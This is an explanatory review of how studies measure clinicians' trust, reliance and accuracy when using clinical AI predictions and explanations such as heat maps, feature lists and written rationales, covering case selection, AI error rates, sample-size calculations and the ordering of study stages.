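# Measuring how clinicians trust, rely on and perform with AI predictions and explanations

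## What these studies ask and the terms they use

Clinical AI systems estimate things that doctors and nurses also judge, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or how likely a patient is to deteriorate overnight. The clinician usually makes the final decision, so a system's value depends on how its output affects their judgement. A growing number of experiments measure this effect, and many also test whether showing clinicians why the AI made its prediction helps.

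A stage is a part of a study in which clinicians judge cases with a fixed amount of AI information. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment with three stages, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They first diagnosed each case without AI. They could then revise their diagnosis after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heat map of the parts of the scan that most influenced the prediction. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The last gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decision changes that the heat maps prompted were incorrect.

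The AI can affect more than the surgeon's accuracy. If its prediction matches the surgeon's first diagnosis, the diagnosis stays the same, but the surgeon's confidence in it probably rises. If the prediction differs, the surgeon may switch to it, which is reliance, and may also gain or lose trust in the system. A heat map centred on the spot that already worried the surgeon may reassure even when the prediction is wrong, while one centred on the edge of the skull may lead the surgeon to drop a correct prediction.

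The stages a study compares also matter. The neurosurgeons gained 6 percentage points in all, 5.2 of them from the prediction alone. A study that compared only unaided reading with "AI plus explanation" would have shown just the total gain, which a careless reader could have attributed entirely to the heat map.

### The explanations clinicians see

Here, an explanation is anything that accompanies a prediction to show why the model made it. People want explanations because the most accurate models are too complex for a person to follow from input to output, as Holm (2023) points out in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Developers produce most explanations by running a second procedure on the finished model, so these explanations give a simplified account of it.

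Heat maps are the most common explanations in imaging. They colour each region of an image by its weight in the prediction, which shows the clinician where to look but not what mattered there. Holm calls this an interpretability gap, which clinicians tend to fill by assuming that the model used whatever they themselves find important in the highlighted area. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a highlighted kidney, in which the clinician recognises the organ but the model may have responded to a spurious pattern in the same pixels.

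The usual explanation format for patient records is a feature list, which ranks measurements by how much each one raised or lowered the prediction. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In their worked example, the main reason for a high score was the oxygen concentration the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission. Cinà and colleagues consider such lists easier to check than heat maps because a glucose value, unlike a pixel, has a plain meaning. A feature list does not show whether a measurement causes the danger or only accompanies it.

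Brown and colleagues also tested two types of explanation related to the feature list. A counterfactual shows the smallest change to the record that would alter the prediction. In their example, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less oxygen and a higher blood pressure would have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, almost regardless of the other measurements. Both describe the model and can mislead a reader who takes them to describe the patient. For example, turning down a patient's oxygen might lower the risk score without making the patient safer.

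Some systems show similar cases, meaning earlier patients whose diagnosis is known. Others show prototypes, which are typical examples that the model learned in training and compares with parts of the new image. Clinicians can weigh these comparisons much as they weigh their own past cases, but they cannot see which similarity the model used. Two scans may match in lesion shape or in scanner settings.

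Written rationales give the reasons for a prediction in sentences, and language models now produce many of them. A sentence can name a feature that a heat map only highlights, but it can also sound right without matching anything the model computed. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports a controlled study of 63 surgeons and physicians ordering blood products before operations, in which clinician-friendly formats earned higher trust and acceptance than raw feature charts. It also cites a warning that fluent language may itself persuade people to accept too much.

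Cited sources are the guidelines, articles or record entries that a system attaches to its answer. For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues asked clinicians, patients, students and others at a Geneva hospital what transparency should include. The origin of the information was among the most frequent answers. A citation lets the clinician check a statement, but it does not show that the AI derived its answer from that source or that a cited guideline fits the patient.

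### Trust and reliance

The standard definitions of trust and reliance predate clinical AI and come from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far the AI's advice changes the person's decision. Researchers therefore measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing their decisions.

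Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect this sequence. A researcher who defines trust as use will therefore attribute the effects of a busy shift to trust.

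Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only loosely, and a clinician can show one without the other. A doctor on a night shift may trust a sepsis alert but never open it because they are in the middle of a resuscitation. A colleague with forty X-rays to clear may doubt the AI reader but accept its results because checking each one would take until morning. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

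Some papers use these terms differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is an intention in Lee and See's sequence. It also counts clinicians overriding AI decisions as one measure of trust. Comparing two papers on "trust" therefore requires checking what each one recorded.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it otherwise. For numerical estimates, such as the age of a pregnancy, both the clinician and the AI are usually somewhat off, so it means following the AI only when its estimate is closer to the truth. Over-reliance is following advice that was worse than one's own judgement, and under-reliance is ignoring advice that was better. Lee and See open with an older example of over-reliance, in which the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*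 relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of under-reliance is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. In medicine, according to Bjelogrlic and colleagues, novices tend to over-rely on AI because they detect fewer of its errors, while experts may tend to under-rely on it.

All three terms depend on the truth about the case, which the clinician does not know when deciding. A clinician can reason well and still follow a wrong prediction, so researchers judge reliance over many cases.

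### Whether clinical AI needs explanations

The usual argument for explanations is that clinicians hesitate to use even accurate systems because they cannot see the reasons behind a prediction. With explanations, clinicians would trust the system more and therefore use it, and their decisions would improve because the system is accurate.

The first link has a fair amount of support. Brown and colleagues found that feature lists, counterfactuals and rules all raised self-rated trust among 39 nurses and physicians, with feature lists having the clearest effect. Participants saw five synthetic patients, all of whom the model had flagged as high-risk, and rated whether each explanation had increased their trust. This design cannot show whether that trust was warranted. Ud Din and colleagues report that trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 imaging studies that measured it explicitly.

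The later links in the chain are weaker, because using the AI more helps only when the AI is right. Only six of the imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit and two found harm.

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against requiring explanations, in an article that called current approaches a "false hope". As Holm describes their position, clinicians should rely on a system because researchers have validated it thoroughly in many different populations and shown that it improves patient outcomes without disproportionately harming marginalised groups. This evidence bears directly on whether trust is justified and care improves. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands because they have passed randomised trials. On this view, explanations of single predictions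 can even do harm, since they may not show how the model actually produced the prediction and may leave clinicians wrongly believing that they understand it. The three accept that explanations can help developers study a model's general behaviour.

Holm replies that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a validated system, but that patients are owed more when they share in the decision. If an AI ranks treatments for breast cancer and puts removal of both breasts first, the patient will want to know why that option is better than the others, and a report of the system's accuracy does not explain this. Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between validation and explanation. They argue that hospitals should validate every system and can then consider separately whether its users need explanations. They add that an explanation may expose an error in a single case, for instance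 by showing that the model treated as harmless a laboratory result that the clinician finds alarming.

A validated system may still fail in a place unlike the one where researchers tested it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. They doubt that explanations would solve this problem. A clinician can compare the patient with the people in the training data without an explanation of the individual prediction, and a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Across the 34 papers in their review, they found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one over time.

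Part of this disagreement is ethical, and no experiment will settle what a patient is entitled to hear. The rest is a factual question about whether clinicians who see an explanation are better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Developers often evaluate explanations with scores that a computer can calculate, such as faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model did, and sparsity, which is how few features it uses. These scores are useful for finding defective methods. But a perfectly faithful heat map of a wrong prediction protects the patient only if the clinician notices the error, and the scores don't measure that because they are calculated without clinicians. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that these measures don't correlate directly with clinical usefulness. Cinà and colleagues also acknowledge that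 there is no agreed correct explanation to score against.

AI explanations are still rarely tested with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) bases the figure in its title on 18,254 papers. Many of the tests that do exist cannot isolate the explanation's effect. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) examined 607 papers with user studies and found that most lacked safeguards such as a baseline for comparison or a placebo explanation, which looks like a reason but carries no information.

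### How mixed the findings on trust are

The scoping review by Strong and colleagues is the broadest recent survey of the clinical evidence. It covers 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare from January 2015 to October 2025. Only 57 of the studies measured trust explicitly. The findings fall into overlapping groups.

| Finding related to trust | Studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
| Higher trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI | 28 |
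| Favourable changes in behaviour, such as fewer overrides | 11 |
| Trust in line with the AI's competence | 11 |
| Over-reliance, under-reliance or other negative effects | 10 |
| No change, or mixed effects | 5 |

The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it combines trust with clinicians' confidence in their own decisions and their willingness to use the system. The 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty had mixed results. These features improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy in 38 studies, but in 22, some formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely too much on the AI. Because these counts total 60, at least seven studies found both benefits and drawbacks.

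Strong and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and they suspect that positive results are over-represented. The way the studies measured trust also limits the findings about it. Forty-one of the 57 studies used self-reports and 17 observed behaviour, while only six measured calibration, such as whether clinicians trusted the AI when it was correct. Most of the studies therefore did not distinguish trust in a good system from trust in a poor one.

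## Choosing the clinicians, the cases and the AI's errors

To show whether clinicians can tell right predictions from wrong ones, a study must include cases that the AI gets wrong but the clinicians could have judged correctly alone. How often this happens depends on which clinicians take part, which cases they see and where the AI's answers come from.

### Expertise in the task

Researchers need to define expertise by the task, because a senior doctor can be a novice at the judgement being studied. An emergency physician with twenty years' experience may look at chest X-rays on every shift but have little formal training in reading them. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists as task experts and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine as non-experts.

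All participants diagnosed the same eight chest X-rays online. Each X-ray came with written advice that gave findings and a proposed diagnosis. In four randomly chosen cases, arrows on the image also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist on the research team had prepared all the advice, and all of it was correct. Some participants read that it came from an AI model, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The analysis left out two cases because no arrows were available for them.

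The arrows raised the internal and emergency physicians' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.4 points (p = 0.12). This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than the paper's title implies. A significant and a non-significant result can easily come from the same underlying effect, and the published model did not include a test of whether the arrows helped one group more than the other. The radiologists also had little room to improve, as they were right 94.6% of the time when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists too.

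The scoring also limits the result. The advice was always correct, so agreeing with it counted as accurate, and a physician who accepted all of it would have scored 100%. The gain therefore shows that arrows made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, but the arrows might have made wrong advice more persuasive too.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with the same cases that did include wrong advice. The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases and came without arrows. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice among 138 radiologists, and 38 points lower among 127 internal and emergency physicians. Wrong advice lowered the radiologists' ratings of advice quality much more than the other physicians' ratings, yet 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, compared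 with 42% of the other physicians.

Evidence is mixed on whether experience within a specialty predicts how much a clinician benefits from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that years of practice, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who benefited, and that accuracy without AI predicted it poorly. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, although many of its subgroups contained a single reader.

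Experience seems to matter more when the AI is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had only nine readers, false alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but the share did not change among very experienced readers. These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, who averaged over a real model's mostly accurate predictions and so learned little about how well readers resist wrong ones.

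Recruitment should start with the people who would use the system. If both radiologists and emergency physicians would use it, the study needs enough of each to test the difference between them directly. This is hard to achieve. A 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues planned for 128 in each group and fell short in both.

### Difficulty, disease mix and the truth

The AI can't improve clinicians' performance on very easy cases. Very hard cases are uninformative about over-reliance, because a clinician who would have been wrong without the AI has no correct judgement to abandon. Including cases of varied difficulty avoids both problems, and a pilot with clinicians outside the study can confirm that the difficulty varies enough. Using mostly rare, puzzling cases would make effects easier to detect, but the results would apply less to ordinary work.

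Reader studies, in which clinicians judge stored cases outside routine care, usually include a far higher proportion of sick patients than clinics do. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a plausible figure for breast screening, 5,000 mammograms would contain only about 30 cancers, so researchers enrich the set with cancer cases.

Enrichment changes how clinicians read cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists re-read the mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later. Sensitivity here is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologists recalled for further tests, and specificity is the share of healthy women they did not recall.

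| Reading of the same mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists, who hadn't been told how common cancer was, gradually noticed that it was unusually common in these cases and began to flag more women. Other differences may have contributed, since the original readers also knew about earlier biopsies and reported symptoms. Enrichment probably altered the apparent effect of the AI too. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so using it led the study readers to flag fewer women, and they found fewer cancers. Yet the AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers, against 64% for the original readers before their consensus discussion, so it might have increased detection in ordinary screening.

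A common remedy is to reweight the results. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and weighted the results to match a cancer rate of 0.6%. The estimated recall rate was 20.8% when an AI read first and 16.8% when a radiologist did. Reweighting corrects the proportions but assumes that readers would behave the same way if cancer were rare, which the Swedish comparison makes doubtful.

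Participants can also learn a skewed view of disease from the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay people used a tool to distinguish dengue, influenza and the common cold, and one version of its model was trained on too many dengue cases. Repeated use could shift people's estimates towards the AI's bias even before they saw its advice on the next case.

All these measures depend on knowing the right answer. Pathology and follow-up give the most reliable answer for cancer, but for many conditions researchers use the labels in a public database or the consensus of an expert panel. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against both database labels and a panel's grades. Fifty-one secondary-school students with no medical training had judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without an AI. The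 AI raised their accuracy against the database labels from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 too borderline to call. Accuracy on the other 27, scored against the panel's grades, rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

Most of the original gain had come from the borderline images. The model had learned from the same database's labels, so on unclear images it steered students towards the database's conventions. The share of AI-assisted decisions that agreed with a wrong prediction also fell from 15.6% to 7.8%, partly because the borderline images had been removed and partly because some labels had changed. The panel was an imperfect reference standard, since its members often disagreed on exact grades. Researchers should decide in advance who sets the correct answers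 and how to handle unclear cases, then check whether another reasonable choice changes the result.

### Where the AI's answers come from

Using real model output shows most directly how one system affects clinicians on cases like those in the study. But good systems rarely make large errors. In Yu and colleagues' study, radiologists gave probabilities for 15 findings on chest X-rays with help from a real model. The model was within 20 points of the truth on a 100-point scale in 176,130 assessments, and in these the radiologists' error shrank by an average of 0.7 points. The model was more than 80 points off in only 371 assessments. In those, the radiologists' error grew by 16.8 points, but the plausible range was wide, from 9.4 to 24.3, because there were so few assessments.

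Simulated advice lets researchers place errors where they want them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, told six radiologists that they were evaluating several AI programs, but a radiologist had actually chosen every result, including 12 errors in 90 chest X-rays. For the four cancers that the simulated results marked as normal, radiologists failed to request a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings without the results and in 21% to 33% of readings with them, depending on how the results were presented.

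The same radiologists read the same images with and without the false results, so the experiment gives good evidence that wrong advice caused mistakes. It cannot show how often a real product would mislead them, since a real model might never make those errors. Simulation also requires participants to believe the cover story, and one of the six radiologists was excluded for not believing it. The arrows used as explanations in Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment came from a radiologist who knew the diagnosis, so the experiment shows the effect of accurate arrows, which may help clinicians more than a heat map would.

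As a compromise, Baltay and colleagues took predictions and heat maps from a real model but selected the images so that it would be right on 35 and wrong on 15. They reasoned that participants would have few chances to over-rely on a nearly perfect model and would dismiss a very poor one. This approach preserves the model's real mistakes and the explanations that came with them, but the average benefit reflects an error rate that the researchers chose.

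Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions solves part of this problem. If *e* is the AI's error rate in practice, the expected accuracy of its users is:

(1 − *e*) × accuracy with right predictions + *e* × accuracy with wrong predictions

Suppose clinicians score 90% when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong. They would average 78% in a study where the AI errs in 30% of cases, but 88% with a system that errs in 5%. This calculation assumes that they treat advice the same way at both error rates, and they may not. In Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, participants also saw wrong advice, and they rated correct AI advice 4.96 out of 7. Participants in the 2023 experiment saw no wrong advice and rated equivalent advice 5.28.

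### What participants know about the AI

Whether people follow advice depends partly on how accurate they think it is, so researchers have to decide what to tell participants about the AI's accuracy. In a 2023 study, Gaube and colleagues described the AI as performing on par with experts. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that each program scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a melanoma experiment in which 116 clinicians saw the AI's sensitivity and specificity beside its diagnosis.

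How the AI's accuracy is described may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified invented tissue samples after reading that the AI was 20% wrong, that it was 80% correct, or nothing about its accuracy. According to the paper's full title, warning people about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. Participants also draw conclusions from early cases. In their mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

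A sensible default is to tell participants what a hospital would tell its staff: how many sick patients the AI misses, how many false alarms it raises, and where it is known to fail. If the researchers have selected extra cases that the AI gets wrong, they should also say that it will make more errors in the study than in normal use. Otherwise, the stated error rates will be wrong for the cases participants see. Researchers can disclose all of this without revealing which predictions are wrong.

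Training should use practice cases that are separate from the study cases. Before their study began, Sossavi and colleagues had the radiologists who would review the first reading spend 30 minutes on ten such cases and a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures. Participants also need some training on the explanations. They should learn what a heat map's colours represent, see heat maps alongside both right and wrong predictions, and answer a few questions to check that they understand.

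Untrained readers can misread even a single number. Baltay and colleagues displayed a confidence score on which 0% meant the model was exactly undecided. They acknowledge that students may have thought it meant the AI was almost certainly wrong, but they did not test this. Training can also be a variable in the experiment. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared an informative tutorial with a reflective one, each with and without explanations of the AI's output.

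### How many AI errors a study needs

Many AI errors can't be used to measure over-reliance because the clinician's first answer was also wrong. One important measure, relative self-reliance (RSR), is how often clinicians keep a correct first answer when the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), only 48 of 736 physician decisions (6.5%) counted towards RSR because they combined a correct first answer with an AI error.

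The number of informative decisions needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an RSR near 65% and a margin of 10 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.01, or about 88 informative decisions. If only 6.5% of decisions are informative, the study needs about 1,350 decisions in all, or about 85 physicians answering 16 questions each.

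The formula treats every decision as independent, but a physician who defers to the AI once is likely to do so again. If each physician contributes *m* informative decisions whose outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four such decisions per physician and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6 and the total rises to about 2,160.

Testing whether an explanation raises RSR takes far more decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75%, a study with two separate groups needs about 326 informative decisions in each group. If the same proportion of decisions is informative as before, that means about 5,000 decisions per group. Using the same clinicians in both conditions can reduce this number, but few studies collect nearly enough decisions.

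The practical solution is to include more AI errors. If the AI were wrong in 30% of cases and clinicians were right in half of those, 15% of decisions would be informative, and about 590 decisions in total would be enough for the original 10-point margin. The errors also need to differ from one another. In Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more on some X-rays than on others, so a result based on two or three errors may mostly reflect those images, however many people judge them.

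### The realism of reader studies

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments of this kind miss much of how clinicians use decision support. Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, and a record of whether they accepted it does not capture this. Experiments also usually present the AI's output as a second opinion during the decision, but in a hospital the same output may arrive as an alert after the doctor has placed the order.

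Their other two objections concern the clinician's wider goals. A wrong AI diagnosis that "misleads" a participant might in practice prompt another test, which could still improve the outcome. Clinicians may also use the AI in ways nobody planned, such as citing an explanation to justify a decision to colleagues. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring trust and reliance, but in realistic work, for example by asking radiologists for a free-text diagnosis and measuring what happens after it.

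Evidence from routine care supports part of this criticism. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on a tool that checked clinicians' work during visits. The share of visits in which its first check raised the most serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who did not. The clinicians who saw them had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out, which a one-afternoon study cannot detect.

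Better experiments can address some of the objections. Numerical estimates can capture partial reliance, and participants can choose the next step instead of a diagnosis, as the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study did when they decided on follow-up scans. Some clinical tasks are also narrow in practice, such as a screening radiologist's decision whether to recall each woman.

The stronger argument for experiments is that researchers can seldom tell from routine care what a clinician would have decided without the AI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could choose whether to open each examination in the AI-supported viewer. Some used it for examinations that the AI had already marked as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The mammograms read with and without the viewer therefore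 differed before anyone read them, and the researchers had to change their analysis. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by deciding which clinicians see the AI's output on which cases.

Performance on test cases is also somewhat related to performance in clinical work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* reports that, among 41 screening readers, those with higher sensitivity on a test set tended to improve more in real cancer detection (correlation 0.69). The study was small and did not involve AI.

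Sivaraman and colleagues' warning about applying results from one AI role to another is harder to address. An experiment in which the AI offers a second opinion on every scan is of little use for predicting how clinicians would respond to the same model as an overnight alarm, even if the clinicians and patients are the same.

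## Ordering the stages

After choosing the clinicians and the cases, researchers have to decide when each clinician sees the prediction and when they see the explanation. Researchers can use one of four basic designs or combine them. Performance, reliance or trust might change between stages for reasons other than the prediction or explanation, and each design rules out only some of these reasons.

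### Separate sessions

In the simplest design, clinicians judge the same cases several times and get more information in each session.

| Session | Cases | What clinicians see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A | The case |
| 2 | Set A | The case and the prediction |
| 3 | Set A | The case, the prediction and the explanation |

The change from session 1 to session 2 estimates the effect of the prediction, and the change from session 2 to session 3 estimates what the explanation adds. Researchers compare each clinician's results across sessions, so differences in skill between clinicians matter less and a fairly small study can be informative. They can also ask clinicians about trust after they use the predictions alone, and again after they use the explanations.

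When all participants go through the sessions in the same order, practice, memory of the cases, fatigue and growing familiarity with the AI can all be mistaken for effects of the explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, with at least 24 hours between sessions. They note that some participants may have been more confident in the last session because they were doing the task for the third time.

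### Revision within a case

Clinicians can also go through every stage on one case before they move on to the next:

> Case → first answer → prediction → second answer → explanation → final answer → next case

This design isolates how each new piece of information changes one clinician's mind about one case. Practice has little effect because the three answers are only minutes apart. Memory is not a problem because the clinician still has the case in view. For that reason, *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018), a review of 110 imaging experiments, excluded such designs from its analysis of memory bias.

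However, the effect of a second look can be mistaken for an effect of the AI. A clinician who studies a scan again may notice something new without any help, or may take the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Confidence may also rise because the clinician has gone over the same decision three times.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 27 master's students, not clinicians. The students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and earned money for each correct answer. They read that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The explanation was a heat map in one half of the experiment and a rationale written by a language model in the other.

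| Answer | New information | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| Second | The AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| Third | The explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, and the explanation did not raise it further (p = 0.96). Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation (p = 0.010). The explanation also did not help them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of their answers were correct both before and after the explanation.

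It is less certain that the explanations caused the rise in confidence, because no group of students answered a third time without an explanation. Answering a second time did not raise confidence, which counts against an effect of repetition. But many students had just learned that the AI disagreed with them, which could have cancelled out any such effect.

The experiment was also small, and its stopping rule makes the averages harder to interpret. Each half ended once a student's first answer differed from the AI's on four puzzles, so students saw fewer puzzles if they disagreed with the AI more often. The order of the explanations may have mattered too. Students who started with written rationales scored 43.1% early in the task, compared with 20.0% for those who started with heat maps. Cohen and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because the groups were small.

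### Separate arms

Researchers can avoid repeated answers altogether by assigning each clinician at random to one way of working.

| Arm | What clinicians see with every case |
|---|---|
| 1 | The case |
| 2 | The case and the prediction |
| 3 | The case, the prediction and the explanation |

The difference between arms 2 and 3 isolates the effect of the explanation. Clinicians in both arms gain the same practice and grow equally tired, and nobody sees a case twice. Each clinician also uses the AI much as they would use a finished product.

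In a small study, though, one arm may do better because it happens to contain better clinicians. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues rejected this design for their experiment with 227 radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because at radiologists' rates they could only afford a sample large enough to detect very large effects. If everyone reads some cases unaided at the start, researchers can balance the arms on accuracy or adjust for it.

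The arms also need to show the same predictions. After their three-stage experiment, Cohen and colleagues ran another that assigned 100 students to five arms, using puzzles on which the AI was right six times out of ten. Students scored 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four arms with it. Adding a heat map, a written rationale or the AI's probabilities to the prediction made no significant difference. This supports the earlier finding without asking anyone to answer three times. But the arm with predictions alone used a mixture of two models, while each of the other arms used one, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the explanations.

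A third experiment used logic questions from the admission test for American law schools, and all its predictions came from one model. The 20 students who saw the model's written rationales scored 72.5%, while the 20 who saw only its answers scored 48.5%. The finding that explanations add nothing therefore does not hold for every task. The experiments used different tasks, models and explanations, so they cannot show which of these caused the different results.

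### Crossover

In a crossover, each clinician works under both conditions. Counterbalancing means that half of them start with one condition and half with the other.

| Group | First session | Second session, after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the clinicians | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| The other half | Prediction and explanation | Prediction only |

A crossover compares the conditions within each clinician. Practice and fatigue affect whichever condition comes second, so they largely cancel out if equal groups start with each condition. Researchers can also counterbalance the cases. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, each of 16 readers judged 30 prostate MRI cases, 15 with AI and 15 without. Four weeks later, they read the same cases with the conditions swapped.

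Counterbalancing cannot remove the effect of a lesson that clinicians carry from one condition into the other. Suppose the explanations reveal that a model reacts to pacemakers. Clinicians who see the explanations first will still distrust the model's predictions for patients with pacemakers in the second session, when they see predictions alone. They will then do unusually well in that session, and the explanations will seem less useful than they are. A longer break does not solve this, because clinicians may remember the lesson long after they have forgotten the cases. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing the two groups in the first session only, before anything has carried over.

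Some studies counterbalance one comparison but not another. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists used two versions of an AI in random order, with a month between them. In each session they first read every chest X-ray unaided. The random order balances the comparison between versions, but the aided reading always came second, and the analysis did not adjust for that.

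### Separating the explanation from the order

In a three-stage study, the explanation normally comes last because clinicians cannot forget what it taught them about the AI. This fixed order can hide a real benefit of the explanation or create a false one, because other things also change between the last two stages. Practice and memory usually improve performance in the final stage, while fatigue worsens it. Familiarity with the AI can do either, since clinicians may learn when it fails or just get used to accepting its answers.

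Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much order matters, because they compared three designs. Radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. One group worked through these conditions in random order, with new patients each time. A second group saw the same patients in every condition, at least two weeks apart, and a third always read without AI first. Order had no detectable effect on the quality of diagnoses, but radiologists became faster as they got used to the software.

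That is reassuring for studies of experts doing a familiar job, but less so for studies that compare reading times. Practice may matter more when the task is new to participants. The experiment also included no explanations, which participants need some practice to learn to use.

Clinicians can still remember cases after a short gap between sessions. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays without being told that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, they saw new X-rays of six of the same patients, mixed with X-rays of six other people. They said they remembered 50% of the repeated patients and 20% of the new ones, so some of their recognition was real. Identical images would probably be easier to recognise, but a larger set would be harder to remember. The experiment did not test whether the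 radiologists remembered their earlier diagnoses, which would distort a second reading more than vague familiarity would.

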